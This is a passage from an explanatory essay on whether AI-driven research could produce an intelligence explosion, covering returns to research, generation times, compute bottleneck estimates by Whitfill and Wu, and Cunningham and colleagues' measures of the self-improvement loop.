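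Time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months.

| Efficiency reached (start = 1) | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 8 | 13 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| 1,024 | 20 months | 5 years | about 510 years |

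When *r* is 2, doubling times shrink so fast that all later doublings, however many there are, fit into about 20 months. When *r* is 1, efficiency keeps doubling every six months. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress soon becomes very slow.

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so we can't tell which column we are in from Thorstad's evidence that they do. His example of chips even points towards the first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes *r* roughly 5. Chip progress didn't explode because chips weren't designing their own successors and because every new generation needed new factories.

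There is no sudden change at *r* = 1. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about three years if *r* is 1.2 and about twelve if *r* is 0.8. Twelve years would still be remarkably quick, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

An obvious weakness of the model is that it counts workers without accounting for their ability. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this as implausible and distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it gets done on those tasks. If AI can't yet think of a good research question, making it more efficient allows more AI systems to run, but they still can't do that task.

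Ord agrees that the model describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. But he regards it as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more useful. This is a fair answer to the worry about the students once AI can do the whole job of a human researcher, but not before then.

### Why growth would stop short of infinity

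In the first column, efficiency becomes infinite after about 20 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes this would really happen.

One reason is that the loop takes time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of speeding up computers. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI would then think twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year, the third in six months, and so on, so that speed would become infinite after four years. But suppose that designing and making a new generation always takes at least three months. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, which makes the machines 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed doubles every three months from then on.

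Ord calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the *generation time*, and proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Otherwise only a finite number of improvements fit into that time, and their total is finite however large each one is. An AI might rewrite the software around a language model in seconds, but a better way of training the model takes months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines would take decades. Ord expects that AI could greatly shorten many of these times but not bring them close to zero.

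Improvement also has ceilings. An algorithm might become as good as any neural network can be, or there might be no data from which to learn a certain skill. Self-improvement could also stall much earlier because of a flaw in the system that started it. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as AI takes over from people, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth, and finally plateau. The models can't predict the height of that plateau, which matters more than whether a curve on paper goes to infinity.

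### Estimates of *r*

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year, so efficiency triples. They assume research effort has also roughly tripled each year, because the leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. That gives an *r* of about 1, on the border between the cases.

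Other estimates of the growth in efficiency give very different results. If research effort tripled each year, then:

| Estimated yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing, since some cover only the main stage of training and others the whole process. Effort is also hard to measure, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI systems. The available evidence therefore fits both rapid acceleration and a long slowdown.

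Even a good estimate of *r* from the past would combine two effects. Ord sets them out in an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β)

*A* is efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If λ is less than 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work. The ratio λ/β is *r*. (Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that also passes 1 when λ equals β.) The doubling times in the worked cases assume that λ is 1. With more duplication but the same *r*, successive doubling times differ less, so both an explosion and a slowdown are more gradual.

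### Can researchers replace computers?

AI researchers need both ideas and computers to run experiments on. Adding a million AI researchers but no extra computers might leave most of them waiting to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period, while researchers became more expensive. If companies can easily substitute computing for researchers, they should have bought far more computing per employee as its relative price fell.

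The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company uses σ per cent more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by choosing them better, and the condition for an explosion is much the same as *r* > 1. When σ is below 1, the number of computers caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans could have set off the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

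Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as big as the newest AI systems. Such experiments have become more expensive as the systems have grown, even though computing has become cheaper. This model gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

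So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. The employee numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year. They based this on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

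A wrong ratio would not distort σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The problem is worse for the second model, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of big experiments a company could run never changed. The first result is also less secure, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the difference between 0.89 and 2.58 is crucial in their own theory.

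The difficulty of finding further improvements depends on how reliably tests on small models predict what will happen in large ones. AI might become better than people at making such predictions, but we can't tell from past data whether it will.

Companies can also buy more computers. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips, which help to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They expect the economic loop to be slower, though, because chips and power stations take time to build.

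### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and in their model it happens when:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By the estimates they use, doubling software efficiency raises a system's score by about 4.5 points. With an *r* of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. To keep progress steady, the 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research productivity, which means raising it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

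Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point has added only about 9 per cent to productivity since coding agents came into use. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by about half, and each doubling of efficiency takes about a third longer than the last if nothing else grows. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it may be soon, because the effect of each point seems to have been increasing lately.

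The 9 per cent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, in which the effect per point is the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. By this method, companies would have to spend between 30 and 60 per cent of their research budgets on running AI to reach 9 per cent, and at least half to reach 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. Either the engineers overestimate how much AI helps them or the older studies are out of date, and both seem quite possible.

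An acceleration could also be brief. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the cost of training by at most half, and further progress then depends on the other process. AI might also get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at medicine or management.

### What would favour each side

A controlled experiment would provide the most useful evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, perhaps using AI labour because it is cheaper. If teams with twice as much AI labour and the same number of computers made nearly twice as much progress, that would be strong evidence against a computing bottleneck. If the extra labour achieved little until the team also got more computers, Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks would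 look justified. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

OpenAI may already have begun an uncontrolled version of this experiment. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If software efficiency now improves much faster than before, and the company's computers and staff don't explain the change, that will support Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view. If efficiency keeps improving at the old rate despite the extra labour, the returns to research are probably lower than they looked.

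The generation time, meaning the time between one major training run and the next, would also be informative, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report it. If it fell from months to weeks and kept falling, an explosion would be more plausible. If it stayed at a few months, AI progress might still become very fast, but it would be more likely to settle into steady exponential growth.

None of these results would be conclusive. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about how growth works, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns might change later. A capability that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would be accelerating, but it would not necessarily reach infinity in a finite time. He also warns that near the threshold, small measurement errors lead to completely different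 forecasts. The estimates of *r* run from 0.4 to 2.1, so researchers would need much better data just to tell which side of the threshold we are on.
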